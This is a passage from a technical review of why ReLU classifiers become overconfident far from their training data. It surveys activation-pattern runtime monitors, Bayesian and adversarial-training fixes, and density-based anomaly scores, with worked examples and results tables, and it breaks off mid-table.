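On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large open areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. Uncertainty in these areas was less uniform for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. Uncertainty also kept changing along some decision boundaries.

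Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested disagreement much farther out. They generated two overlapping classes in the plane, with most points within 30 units of the origin, and tested models at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units. ReLU ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave almost zero uncertainty at both distances, evidently because their members extrapolated in the same way. Two nonparametric Bayesian models, whose complexity grows with the data, were more uncertain far away.

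The networks' confidence happened to be justified here, because one class had a longer tail and dominated at large distances. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability of each class was 50% everywhere. Only one of the six methods, a nonparametric mixture model, was highly uncertain far from the data.

### Checking whether a region is unbounded

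Since the theorem concerns unbounded regions, a detector might try to flag inputs that fall in one. Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test. They write a region as the set of x with Wx ≤ v, with one row of W for each neuron. The region is bounded exactly when two conditions hold:

- Wx = 0 only for x = 0.
- Some vector y, with every entry at least 1, satisfies Wᵀy = 0.

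Each row of W is an arrow pointing out of the region through one of its potential faces. The second condition means that the arrows add up to zero when multiplied by suitable positive numbers, so the faces enclose the region. For the triangle 111, the arrows are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1), which add up to zero without any scaling. For region 110, they are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1). No positive combination of these adds up to zero, so the region is unbounded.

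Finding y is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. Ponomarchuk and colleagues timed the test on fully connected networks with random weights and about a thousand neurons or input dimensions. They found that repeated rows in W could produce wrong answers, and that one standard solver failed because of rounding problems while another succeeded. They did not test whether trained networks make more errors in unbounded regions.

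Unboundedness alone is unlikely to be a good sign of an anomalous input. If a network has fewer neurons than input dimensions, W maps some nonzero direction to zero, so every region is unbounded. A network with 100 neurons would therefore put every 784-pixel MNIST image in an unbounded region. In a fully connected network, moving an input along such a direction changes no pre-activation. The activation pattern, hidden values and logits all stay the same, so a detector that reads only these can't detect the movement.

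### Inputs with a limited range

A pixel's brightness usually lies between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled without limit, and the theorem does not apply directly. To measure how far outside the valid range one has to go, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

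They then clipped the scaled images to the valid range. On all four datasets, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. These images look strange, because scaling uniform noise by 8 before clipping turns seven in eight pixels fully white, but they are valid inputs. Limiting inputs to the valid range therefore doesn't rule out false confidence.

Natural anomalies often make a network less confident instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied eight datasets of images and text with shifts such as added noise, rotation and a change from photographs to sketches. As inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class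 in the training data, so confidence is usually low.

Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the hidden values. Unfamiliar inputs aligned less well with the directions the trained weights respond to, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases dominated the output. This is compatible with the theorem, because scaling up an input increases its length but keeps its direction, whereas a natural shift also changes its direction. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

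The theorem therefore matters most for inputs with no natural upper limit, such as sensor readings, laboratory values or elapsed time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) reports that predictions can reach their limiting distribution as little as a few years beyond the observed time points. In such applications, inputs that count as far from the data may still be within the range that users care about.

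### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images, trained with the usual objective, and the other half consists of smoothed noise. For each noise image, the method searches for the most confidently classified image nearby, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and trains the network to be less confident there. The search takes 40 steps per noise image, which adds considerable computation to training.

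For a network trained on CIFAR-10, using confidence as the anomaly score gave these AUROCs:

| Anomalous inputs | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.7% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.2% |

After ordinary training, the network was nearly always more confident on the altered noise than on real images. ACET fixed this without increasing the error on ordinary test images, and it also helped with images of house numbers. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are anomalies that resemble the training data.

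An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. With ACET, the median scale needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10. It rose to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, half of the noise images that Hein and colleagues scaled and returned to the valid range still received more than 95% confidence.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the weights

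A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, instead of the single value for each weight that ordinary training picks, and averages its predictions over that distribution. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyzes Gaussian distributions over the weights. The Laplace approximation gives one such distribution, centred on the trained weights and wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit.

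With two classes, let m be the mean logit gap and v its variance. The confidence is then approximately the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), of

z = |m| / √(1 + πv/8)

Far along a ray, m grows in proportion to α and v in proportion to α², so the numerator and denominator of z grow at the same rate and z levels off. In the earlier example, m = 0.5α. If the standard deviation of the gap is also 0.5α, the confidence at scale 20 is 83% instead of 99.995%, and it never rises much further.

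Kristiadi and colleagues proved that placing a probability distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence from approaching 100% far from the data. The limit it approaches can still be high, because it depends on the size of the weights relative to their uncertainty. Widening the distribution lowers this limit but also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs.

In experiments on a two-class version of MNIST, with noise scaled by 100 as the anomaly, the last-layer method raised the AUROC from 0.2% to 99.6%, but it also lowered the average confidence on real digits from 99.9% to 79.4%.

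The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. With noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method had an AUROC of 100.0% on CIFAR-10 but only 9.6% on MNIST, where it was 99.9% confident on the noise. A more elaborate approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 97.3% on MNIST. It took 21.5 seconds instead of 0.9 to classify the MNIST test set, and 151 seconds instead of 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

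The follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds infinitely many ReLU neurons, spaced ever farther from the origin, and replaces the infinite sum with a formula. This makes the variance grow cubically, whereas a finite number of neurons can produce only quadratic growth. The mean grows like α and the standard deviation like α^1.5, so z shrinks to zero. Under the approximations used in the proof, the confidence tends to 1/C for any number of classes C.

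The added variance is close to zero near the origin, where the method assumes the data lie, so one can add it to a trained Bayesian network. A version that also applied it to hidden layers reduced the average FPR95 over five anomalous datasets from 24.8% to 3.6% on MNIST. The reductions were smaller on CIFAR-10 (29.8% to 24.2%) and CIFAR-100 (69.5% to 63.0%). Kristiadi and colleagues tuned this version on synthetic noise, which made its probabilities slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs.

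*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) models the data directly by training a classifier together with two density estimators, one for the task's images and one for other images or noise. Controlling the two densities far from the training data guarantees low confidence there, but the method requires additional models and a choice of what counts as "other".

### What the activation pattern reveals along a ray

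The first step of the proof also applies to activation patterns, which change only finitely many times along any ray. Any score that depends only on the pattern is therefore constant far enough along the ray.

A pattern monitor can still detect inputs far from the data that the classifier labels with high confidence. If the training data lie only in the triangle of the three-neuron network, the monitor flags (5, 5) because its pattern, 110, is new, although the classifier is 99.995% confident. But if the training data include (0.6, 0.9), the monitor has already recorded 110 and also accepts (600, 900). A monitor that measures Hamming distance gives (0.6, 0.9) and (600, 900) the same score because they have the same pattern.

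As an input x is scaled up, the network's biases become negligible by comparison. For almost every direction of x, the activation pattern eventually becomes the one the network would assign to x if all its biases were zero. A pattern monitor can therefore distinguish distant inputs by their direction but not by their length.

In a network without biases, this is true at every scale. Multiplying the input x by a positive α multiplies every pre-activation by α, so no sign changes and αx has the same pattern as x. Each region is therefore a cone with its tip at the origin. Limiting the input range doesn't prevent this, because α can be less than 1. An image dimmed to 1% of its brightness is still a valid image and has the same pattern as the original. This insensitivity to scale could matter in practice, since many large language models also omit biases from their layers.

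Detectors that keep magnitudes do register the scale. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to interventions, takes a theorem from earlier work that uses the same convexity argument to reach the opposite conclusion about detection. A probability density fitted to a ReLU network's outputs on the training data falls to zero along almost every ray, because the outputs grow without bound. The low density marks inputs far along the ray as unfamiliar. The theorem requires the density to have bounded derivatives and the rows of each region's matrix A to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the network has no more outputs than inputs.

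## Runtime monitors that store the on-off patterns seen in training

A monitor that required an exact match across a whole network would flag almost every input, so a usable one has to check fewer neurons and allow small differences. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) presents a monitor that does both. It records which neurons in one late layer are on for the training images, and warns when a new image's pattern is unlike those recorded. The monitor is intended for automated driving. For example, if a network classifies a scooter as a car, the monitor can report that no car in the training data produced a similar pattern.

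### How the monitor works

Engineers build the monitor after training, without changing the network:

1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output and, if the layer is large, a subset of its neurons.
2. Run every training image through the network. If the network classifies the image correctly, add its pattern to the set for that class.
3. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. The enlarged set is the "comfort zone" of the class.

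In operation, the monitor looks for each new image's pattern in the comfort zone of the predicted class. If the pattern is missing, the monitor warns that the training data do not support the network's decision.

Suppose the monitor reads five neurons, and the correctly classified stop signs in the training data produced only the patterns 11000 and 11010. The comfort zone for stop signs then grows quickly with γ:

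| Distance γ | Patterns in the zone | Share of all 32 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6% |
| 1 | 10 | 31% |
| 2 | 22 | 69% |
| 3 | 30 | 94% |
| 4 | 32 | 100% |

If the network classifies a new image as a stop sign and the image's pattern is 11001, the monitor warns at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1, because the pattern differs from 11000 in one position. The pattern 00110 differs from 11010 in three positions, so the monitor warns until γ reaches 3. At γ = 4 the monitor accepts every pattern.

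In a layer of 40 neurons, by contrast, only 821 of about 1.1 trillion patterns lie within distance 2 of any one pattern.

### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

Cheng and colleagues store each comfort zone in a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the bits of a pattern in a fixed order and ends in either "accept" or "reject". The diagram merges identical branches and skips any bit that doesn't affect the result. For the two stop-sign patterns, it tests only whether the first and second bits are 1 and the third and fifth are 0. The whole set can be written as 110-0, where the dash means the fourth bit can be 0 or 1.

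A lookup tests each bit at most once, so lookup time grows only linearly with the number of monitored neurons, however many patterns the diagram holds. Enlarging the comfort zone therefore doesn't slow the monitor down.

Enlarging the zone is also simple, because standard software can free any chosen bit of a diagram. Freeing each bit of 110-0 in turn gives -10-0, 1-0-0, 11--0, 110-0 and 110--, which together cover the ten patterns in the table's row for γ = 1. Repeating the operation on the result gives the zone for γ = 2 without listing individual patterns.

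However, a diagram stays small only if its patterns share a lot of structure. In the worst case, its size grows exponentially with the number of bits. The order of the tests also affects its size. Finding the best order is NP-complete, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret camera images and other sensor data. Engineers use heuristics instead. The practical limit is around 200 bits, according to the 2018 paper, which is far fewer than the number of neurons in most image classifiers.

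This limit is one reason to monitor a single late layer. Another is that late neurons tend to represent high-level features, which bear more directly on the decision than the edges and colors that early neurons detect. If the layer is still too large, Cheng and colleagues compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each neuron and monitor only the neurons with the largest absolute derivatives. When the layer feeds directly into the class scores, this derivative is the weight that connects the neuron to the class. The monitor misses any anomaly that affects only the neurons left out.

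The 2023 survey describes a detector by Olber and colleagues that can avoid the limit by storing all the patterns as an array and using a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with every one of them in parallel. It also covers convolutional layers by reducing each channel to one number and setting the channel's bit with a threshold at a percentile of that number. With such thresholds, the bits no longer show which ReLU neurons are on, so the patterns no longer correspond to linear regions.

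### The original experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers. One classified 98.8% of the MNIST validation images correctly, and the monitor read all 40 neurons in its last hidden layer. The other classified German traffic signs into 43 classes with 96.7% accuracy. Its monitor covered only the stop sign class and read a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer.

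| Data | Distance γ | Images that triggered a warning | Warnings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At γ = 2, MNIST images that triggered a warning were misclassified about 27 times as often as images picked at random.

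But the monitor missed most of the errors at that distance. The network made about 119 errors per 10,000 images. Based on the percentages in the table, the monitor caught 82 of them at γ = 0, 44 at γ = 1 and 19 at γ = 2. Tolerating more differences made each warning more reliable but made the monitor miss more errors.

The stop-sign results look better but come from very few images. The percentages fit a set of 240 images exactly. If so, enlarging the zone from γ = 0 to γ = 3 cut the warnings from 79 to 11 but the errors among them only from 8 to 6, so almost all the warnings it removed were false alarms. With so few errors, the 54.54% could easily have been much higher or lower.

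Cheng and colleagues choose γ by increasing it on labelled validation images until a warning is likely to coincide with an error. This works only if the validation images resemble those the network will receive in use. They also suggest tracking the rate of warnings, since a rise may mean that conditions have changed and the network needs an update.

Both experiments measured errors on ordinary images. The paper gives no detection rates for unfamiliar ones, such as a scooter shown to a network trained without images of scooters. Cheng and colleagues also applied the monitor to a network that picks out the car directly ahead on a highway, but reported no figures.

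A warning proves that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within distance γ of the input's pattern. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify for safety than a statistical detector. The absence of a warning proves much less, because very different inputs can share a pattern.

A later monitor, in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), also records the network's behavior on training inputs the network misclassifies, so it can compare a new input with both correct and incorrect classifications.

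### Allowing for small changes in the input

A neuron that is barely on may switch off after a tiny change in the input. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem in a vehicle on a laboratory race track, whose network turned camera images into waypoints. Even a slight change in daylight could cause false alarms, and adding patterns from validation data to the stored set did not solve the problem.

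Before storing a pattern, Cheng's method works out which of its bits a small change to the input could flip. For each training input, it computes a lower and an upper bound on every monitored neuron's value when each input coordinate moves by up to Δ. The simplest way to compute these bounds is to pass intervals through the network layer by layer, taking the worst case in every weighted sum. The monitor stores a 1 if a neuron's interval lies wholly above zero and a 0 if it lies wholly at or below zero. Otherwise it leaves the bit free.

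In the three-neuron network, a training input of (0.45, 0.5) with Δ = 0.1 lets the first coordinate range from 0.35 to 0.55 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6, so the first two neurons stay on. The third neuron's pre-activation, 1 − x₁ − x₂, ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, so that neuron can be on or off. The monitor therefore stores 11-, which covers 111 and 110, and it accepts the nearby input (0.51, 0.51), whose pattern is 110, although the training input's pattern is 111. Allowing a Hamming distance of 1 from 111 would also accept 101 and 011, which no change of this size can produce.

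An input is guaranteed not to trigger a warning if it lies within Δ of some training input in every coordinate. One can also apply Δ to the values of a hidden layer, and the guarantee then covers inputs whose values in that layer are all within Δ of those of some training input.

The guarantee does not ensure a warning for inputs that are farther away, so a monitor that accepted every pattern would satisfy it. The bounds also tend to be too wide, because they are calculated as if each neuron could take its worst value independently of the others, and the excess usually grows with each layer. Wider bounds leave more bits free, so the monitor accepts more patterns. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms almost never gave a warning.

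On the race track, the best ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62% of normal images, and the robust version did so on 0.125%. Both detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about equally well, although the paper gives no figures for this. At ten images per second, the ordinary monitor would raise a false alarm about every 16 seconds and the robust one about every 80 seconds, which is still frequent for a car that might brake in response.

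### More than one bit per neuron

Cheng's method also allows several bits per neuron. Two bits can encode four intervals, separated by three thresholds. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, for example, a value of −6 gets the code 00, −0.02 gets 01, 0.5 gets 10 and 3 gets 11. This lets the monitor distinguish a neuron that is barely off from one that is far below zero. If a neuron's bounds span several intervals, the monitor stores all of their codes.

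Encoding each neuron with two bits instead of one uses up a decision diagram's limited capacity twice as fast. In their 2023 survey, Cheng and colleagues add that Hamming distance loses its physical meaning. The codes 01 and 10 represent neighboring intervals but differ in both bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one bit but represent intervals with another between them. A detector can avoid this problem by using on-off patterns and numerical values for separate tasks. For example, Yahiaoui and colleagues group training inputs by the Hamming distance between their on-off patterns, then describe each group with numerical ranges.

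### Monitors in a working vehicle

The correct answer is not available while a car is driving, so every monitor has to infer errors indirectly. According to the 2023 survey, engineers can compare the network's output with data from another sensor, with physical laws or with the output for earlier images. They can also inspect the network's internal decision process, as pattern monitors do.

False confidence also occurs with ordinary photographs. Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST digits, and it classified about 4,000 of them as some digit with at least 95% probability.

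Speed also matters, because if the car takes several images to notice that it has missed an obstacle, it may be too late to stop. A lookup in a decision diagram adds very little delay, but a rule that suppresses false alarms by waiting for several warnings in a row adds a full image interval for each extra warning.

The survey mainly criticizes the field for lacking a rigorous method for designing and validating monitors. It cites its own clothing test as an example of poor practice, because testing a monitor on one unfamiliar dataset gives little evidence of how it will behave on others.

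### Patterns as formal specifications

Some researchers use on-off patterns to prove facts about a network, and each proof must state exactly which inputs it covers. Proofs about image classifiers usually cover a small box around one image, in which every pixel may change by up to ε. Real images differ from each other by much more than this. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that even boxes with ε = 0.2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, contained none of the MNIST test images.

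Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, proposed covering all inputs that share an activation pattern instead. Their pattern for a digit requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least a share δ of that digit's training images, and off if it was off for at least that share. All other neurons are free. Lowering δ adds requirements, so it makes the pattern stricter. Adding up their results for the ten digits, over 10,000 test images, gives:

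| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, each requirement excludes at most about 1% of the digit's training images, but a pattern has hundreds of requirements, and together they exclude about a fifth of the test images.

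Geng and colleagues then used Marabou, a program that searches for an input satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exists. For a network with four layers of 256 neurons, they used it to prove that every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 is classified as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of that digit, 959 follow this pattern. They also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once at the same δ, whereas at δ = 1.00 they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

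Such a proof covers only the network's output. If an image of static follows the pattern, the network will also classify it as a 1, so the proof doesn't make the pattern a better test for unfamiliar inputs.

The method worked less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10. No pattern existed at δ = 1.00, so Geng and colleagues lowered δ and combined the patterns with boxes around individual images. They chose seven images that the network was known to misclassify after a small change. With δ = 0.90 and boxes ten times as wide as the smallest they tested, they could rule out one particular wrong class for three of the seven.

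Many of the requirements are unnecessary. In the 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues removed neurons from a pattern one at a time, as long as the verifier Marabou could still prove the result. For the digit 0, this cut the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 71.5% to 98.8%. The process took 751 runs of Marabou, while a randomized version took 33 and reached 93.0% coverage. Used as a monitor, the smaller pattern would raise far fewer false alarms, but it would also accept more anomalies, because it covers an estimated 10⁸ times as much of the input space.

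For VGG-19, a large image classifier, Marabou could not handle the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers. Geng and colleagues instead estimated which neurons mattered and tested the resulting patterns on adversarial images. None of these images matched the patterns, but each pattern matched only about 40% of its class's training images. The attacks were also designed only to fool the classifier, not to match a pattern at the same time.

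Each pattern is also specific to one network, so retraining the network means extracting and proving patterns again. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications from existing algorithms for the same task. These specifications can apply to other networks, and experts can check them against what they know of the field.

### Learning rules from the patterns

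*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns from examples which neurons matter. The tool trains a decision tree on the neurons of one layer to predict a property of the output, such as the class or whether the prediction is correct. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off, the class is 1". Rules may also set numerical thresholds.

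On MNIST, an on-off rule for the digit 2 was right for 94.7% of the test images that satisfied it but covered only 18.4% of the 2s. A rule for the digit 5 with numerical thresholds was right every time and covered 78.2% of the 5s. The verifier Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds, but only for pixel and neuron values within the range seen in its training images. For the rule for 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and timed out on the other three.

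In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) compared an earlier version of Prophecy with two other tools for predicting a network's errors. They found it hard to reproduce the other tools' published results and even harder to run those tools on new data. It was also unclear whether a "true positive" meant a correct prediction or a detected error. In their own comparison, DeepInfer, which derives conditions on the input from the network's weights, generally performed best. Prophecy was the only tool that worked on both images and tabular data without changes.

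The first results on a large modern model were weak. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, which matches images with captions, and tried to predict when it would confuse cars and trucks. They had 263,168 neuron values per image but only 497 images. The best-supported rule for errors was right every time on the training images, but on test images it was right 36% of the time and found 8% of the errors.

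## Scoring an input by how densely training data fill nearby regions

A pattern monitor like that of Cheng and colleagues either accepts or rejects an input, so it accepts a pattern close to one stray training image just as it accepts a pattern close to a thousand. In 2021, Ji and colleagues proposed a graded score that depends on how many training examples have similar patterns and how many of those the network misclassifies.

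### Borrowing evidence from other regions

The standard bound on error within a single region is infinite if the region contains no training examples, so it would give most test images the same score.

Other regions offer indirect evidence, since their formulas share many of the same weights. Ji and colleagues let this evidence count for less as the Hamming distance H between two patterns grows:

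k = exp(−H² / (2ρ²))

The width ρ sets how quickly the weight k falls. The density of a region h is then

P(h) = (N₁k₁ + N₂k₂ + …) / Z

where Nⱼ is the number of training examples in region j and kⱼ is the weight at that region's distance from h. The constant Z makes the densities of all regions add up to 1. Since k is never zero, even an empty region has a positive density.

Each region also gets a smoothed error. A misclassified training example adds k / (N × w) to it, where k is the example's weight at h, N is the total number of training examples, and w is the average of the example's weight over all regions, with denser regions counting for more. Correctly classified examples add nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected smoothed error of h is at most

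smoothed error of h + (1/P(h)) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The proof first limits how much a single example can contribute. The average w includes the region h itself, so w is at least P(h) × k, and no example can add more than 1/(N × P(h)). Because the examples are independent and each contribution has a limited range, Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the probability that their sum differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2Nε²P(h)²). Setting this probability limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the second term of the bound.

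### An example with four neurons

With ρ = 2, the weight is exp(−H²/8), so patterns at distances H = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have weights 1, 0.88, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.14. Suppose a layer has four neurons and 100 training examples produce only two patterns. The network classifies all 60 examples with pattern 1100 correctly, but misclassifies 10 of the 40 with pattern 1101.

No training example has the pattern 1110. It is at distance 1 from 1100 and distance 2 from 1101, so the top of its density formula is 60 × 0.88 + 40 × 0.61, or about 77. Over all 16 patterns these sums come to Z = 960, which gives 1110 a density of 0.080. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

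| Pattern | Training examples | Density | Smoothed error | Second term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 60 | 0.099 | 0.13 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 1101 | 40 | 0.097 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.09 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.05 | 6.18 | 6.23 |

The two empty patterns now have finite and very different scores. The smoothed error is lowest for 0011, because that pattern is farthest from the misclassified examples. Its high bound comes entirely from its low density. If a network classifies every training example correctly, the smoothed error is zero everywhere and the bound ranks inputs by density alone.

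### From a bound to a ranking

All four bounds exceed 1, so they are useless as limits on an error rate. The bounds are far higher for larger layers. With 100 neurons and 42,500 training examples, the second term for a pattern of average density would be about 8 × 10²⁷. Ji and colleagues used the logarithm of the bound only to rank inputs, which is enough for detection.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right for anomalies. It assumes that inputs in each region follow the same distribution as the training data there. It also bounds the smoothed error, which can differ from the region's own error no matter how much data one collects. Finally, the proof treats the network as fixed, but the network was trained on the same examples used to measure its errors, so the measured errors are probably too low.

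The bound holds for any weighting function, so the width ρ has to be chosen by experiment. With a small ρ, the score uses only the most relevant examples, but there are few of them. A very large ρ gives every region almost the same density, so the score no longer distinguishes between inputs. Ji and colleagues chose ρ and δ by how well the score separated correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary validation images, and used no anomalous images for tuning.

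They made two compromises to keep the computation manageable. First, they used only the last ReLU layer, so the network is piecewise linear on each region instead of linear. Second, they counted all 2ᴹ patterns of a layer with M neurons, including patterns that no input can produce. Every training example then contributes the same total to Z, so computing Z takes M + 1 terms instead of 2ᴹ. Counting impossible patterns rescales the densities but doesn't change which of two regions is denser.

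### Tests on CIFAR images

Ji and colleagues compared nine scores on VGG16 and ResNet50, two standard image classifiers, with five training runs for each setting. The closest competitor on average was entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Cluster distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest cluster of training features, also did well for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images were:

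| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Network | Region bound | Entropy | Cluster distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ResNet50 | 91.5% | 85.8% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | VGG16 | 88.6% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 86.2% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 85.8% | 85.3% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ResNet50 | 80.7% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | VGG16 | 79.7% | 78.6% | 56.1% |
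| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 75.0% | 74.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 73.8% | 72.5% | 63.9% |

The region bound was the best of the nine detectors in only three of the eight settings, but it was the most consistent. On average it scored 0.7 percentage points below the best detector, compared with 2.5 for entropy and 5.2 for cluster distance. Its lead over cluster distance in the first row is about as large as the variation between training runs. The results date from 2021 and compare it with detectors of that time.

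In three of four settings, entropy detected the network's mistakes on ordinary images slightly better than the region bound did. With ResNet50, the AUROC was 89.0% for entropy and 88.9% for the region bound on CIFAR-10, and 85.9% and 82.7% on CIFAR-100, the largest gap. Rejecting the images with the worst values of either score raised accuracy on the rest, averaged over thresholds, from 91–92% to 98–99% on CIFAR-10 and from 70–73% to 90–92% on CIFAR-100.

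Entropy also takes much less computation, because it needs only the network's output. The region bound took about 20 minutes of preparation per setting and another 2 to 10 minutes to score the test images. Unlike entropy, the bound also works for networks that predict a number instead of class probabilities.

The region bound tended to score unfamiliar classes as more reliable if they resembled the training classes. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, Ji and colleagues marked which CIFAR-100 classes were mammals or vehicles, like most of the training classes. Unfamiliarity by this measure had a correlation of 0.51 with the score, the highest of the nine methods, compared with 0.25 for entropy. This is sensible for a measure of familiarity, but it also means that a detector is most likely to miss the anomalies that most resemble the training data.

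### Distance to the nearest training pattern

A simpler score is the Hamming distance to the closest training pattern. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) tested it on a much wider range of data in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*. This score is more sensitive to stray training examples than a density is. In the four-neuron example, adding one training example with pattern 0011 would reduce that pattern's distance from 3 to 0 but raise its density only from 0.022 to 0.023.

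Olber and colleagues use several layers. In convolutional layers, they apply their percentile threshold to the largest value in each channel. They set a separate distance limit for each layer and combine the layers' results by voting or by adding the scores.

In *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) give a reason to expect bits to be enough. If a ReLU neuron is off for a training image, that image has no effect on the neuron's incoming weights, so the pattern records which neurons the image helped to train. However, the neurons' values may still be informative. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to the convolutional bits, because a channel can be active and still fall below the percentile threshold.

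Each experiment used three datasets, one to train the classifier, another to tune the detector on anomalies, and a third to supply new anomalies for the test. This is stricter than tuning and testing on the same kind of anomaly. Across 308 experiments with seven datasets, the nearest-pattern score had the highest average AUROC on both networks. On VGG16 it averaged 91.4%, against 88.4% for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class. On ResNet50 it averaged 85.7%, almost the same as the 85.6% for ODIN, a method based on adjusted softmax confidence.

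The averages don't show how much the results differed between training datasets. On VGG16 trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the nearest-pattern score reached 92.9%, compared with 84.3% for Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-10, it reached 83.6%, compared with 91.5% for ODIN. On ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 66.1%, compared with 76.0% for ODIN.

The score also depends heavily on its settings. For one layer of a VGG16 trained on pictures of clothing, a threshold at the 30th percentile separated the clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. A threshold at the 90th percentile gave 64% and 79%. An engineer who doesn't know which anomalies to expect can't tell which setting is better.

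The method took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG16, including the comparison with the stored patterns, while Mahalanobis distance took 217 milliseconds.

Detectors can rank very differently from one study to the next. Ji and colleagues also tested a class-distance score from the same earlier work as the Mahalanobis method. On ResNet50, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 46.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that they tuned every method without anomalous images.

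### When distant inputs have similar patterns

Density and nearest-pattern scores both assume that inputs with similar patterns are alike. Folding can break this assumption. Take the folding function ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), and feed its output minus 0.5 into a third ReLU neuron:

| Input x | Pattern | Hamming distance from the first pattern |
|---|---|---|
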